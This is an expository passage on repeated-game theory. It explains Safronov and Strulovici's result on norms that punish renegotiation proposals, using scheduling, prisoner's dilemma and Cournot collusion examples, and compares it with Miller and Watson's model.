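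Suppose two patient players repeat the scheduling game. They alternate between slots 1 and 2 but fail to meet 40% of the time, so each averages 1.2. Both would average 2 if they met every time, and player 1 could propose this. But they follow a *norm* that covers responses to proposals as well as actions. Under this norm, if player 2 rejects the proposal, they choose slot 2 almost every time. Player 2 then gets nearly 3 and player 1 gets little more than 1, so player 1 doesn't make the proposal. The norm deters player 2 from proposing in the same way, so they keep an arrangement that they know is worse for both of them.

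Players can't rely on first proposing to abolish the rule for punishing proposers, because that proposal can also be punished under the norm.

A norm cannot in this way deter player 1 from proposing that they always meet in slot 2. Player 2 has no reason to refuse, because no reward for refusing could be better. Player 1 can therefore secure a payoff of 1 by giving in, as in Rabin's model. Safronov and Strulovici's main theorem generalizes this argument. Among the feasible payoff pairs that give player 1 at least the minimax, v₁ is player 1's share of the pair that is best for player 2. The definition of v₂ is the same with the players exchanged. If the players are patient, a norm can sustain any feasible payoffs above v₁ and v₂, however often the players can make proposals. If proposals are frequent enough, no norm can sustain less for either player. When chances to propose are rarer, norms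 that give a player less may survive.

In the scheduling game, v₁ and v₂ are both 1, which equals the Pareto meet minimum. If one outcome is best for both players, either can propose it and the other gains nothing by refusing, so only that outcome survives. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who gives in completely gets no more than the minimax payoff, so renegotiation imposes no restriction and the folk theorem holds in full.

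Safronov and Strulovici suggest that a regulator might encourage such a norm among firms to prevent collusion. If one Cournot competitor proposed a cartel, the other could refuse and become the market leader, producing more while the proposer produced less. With the demand used earlier, however, the leader would earn 1/2, the same as an equal share of the collusive profit. The proposer could offer the other firm 0.55 and keep 0.45, slightly more than the 4/9 that each earns by competing. The reward for refusing would therefore need to be larger, such as most of the collusive profit.

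In games with more than two players, Safronov and Strulovici let the whole group vote publicly on each proposal. The more votes a proposal needs, the more inefficient outcomes a norm can sustain. Their model excludes private deals within smaller groups, which coalition-proofness was designed to address.

For patient players in the prisoner's dilemma, Miller and Watson's model predicts full cooperation, while Safronov and Strulovici's also allows average payoffs barely above 0. Payments account for part of the difference, but Safronov and Strulovici note that Miller and Watson's model also places no restriction on payoffs if a breakdown can be blamed on the proposer. Miller and Watson's no-fault assumption is reasonable for two business partners who can discuss an offer and put it aside. It is harder to defend under a dictatorship, another of Safronov and Strulovici's examples, where citizens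 may reward anyone who reports a proposed revolt.
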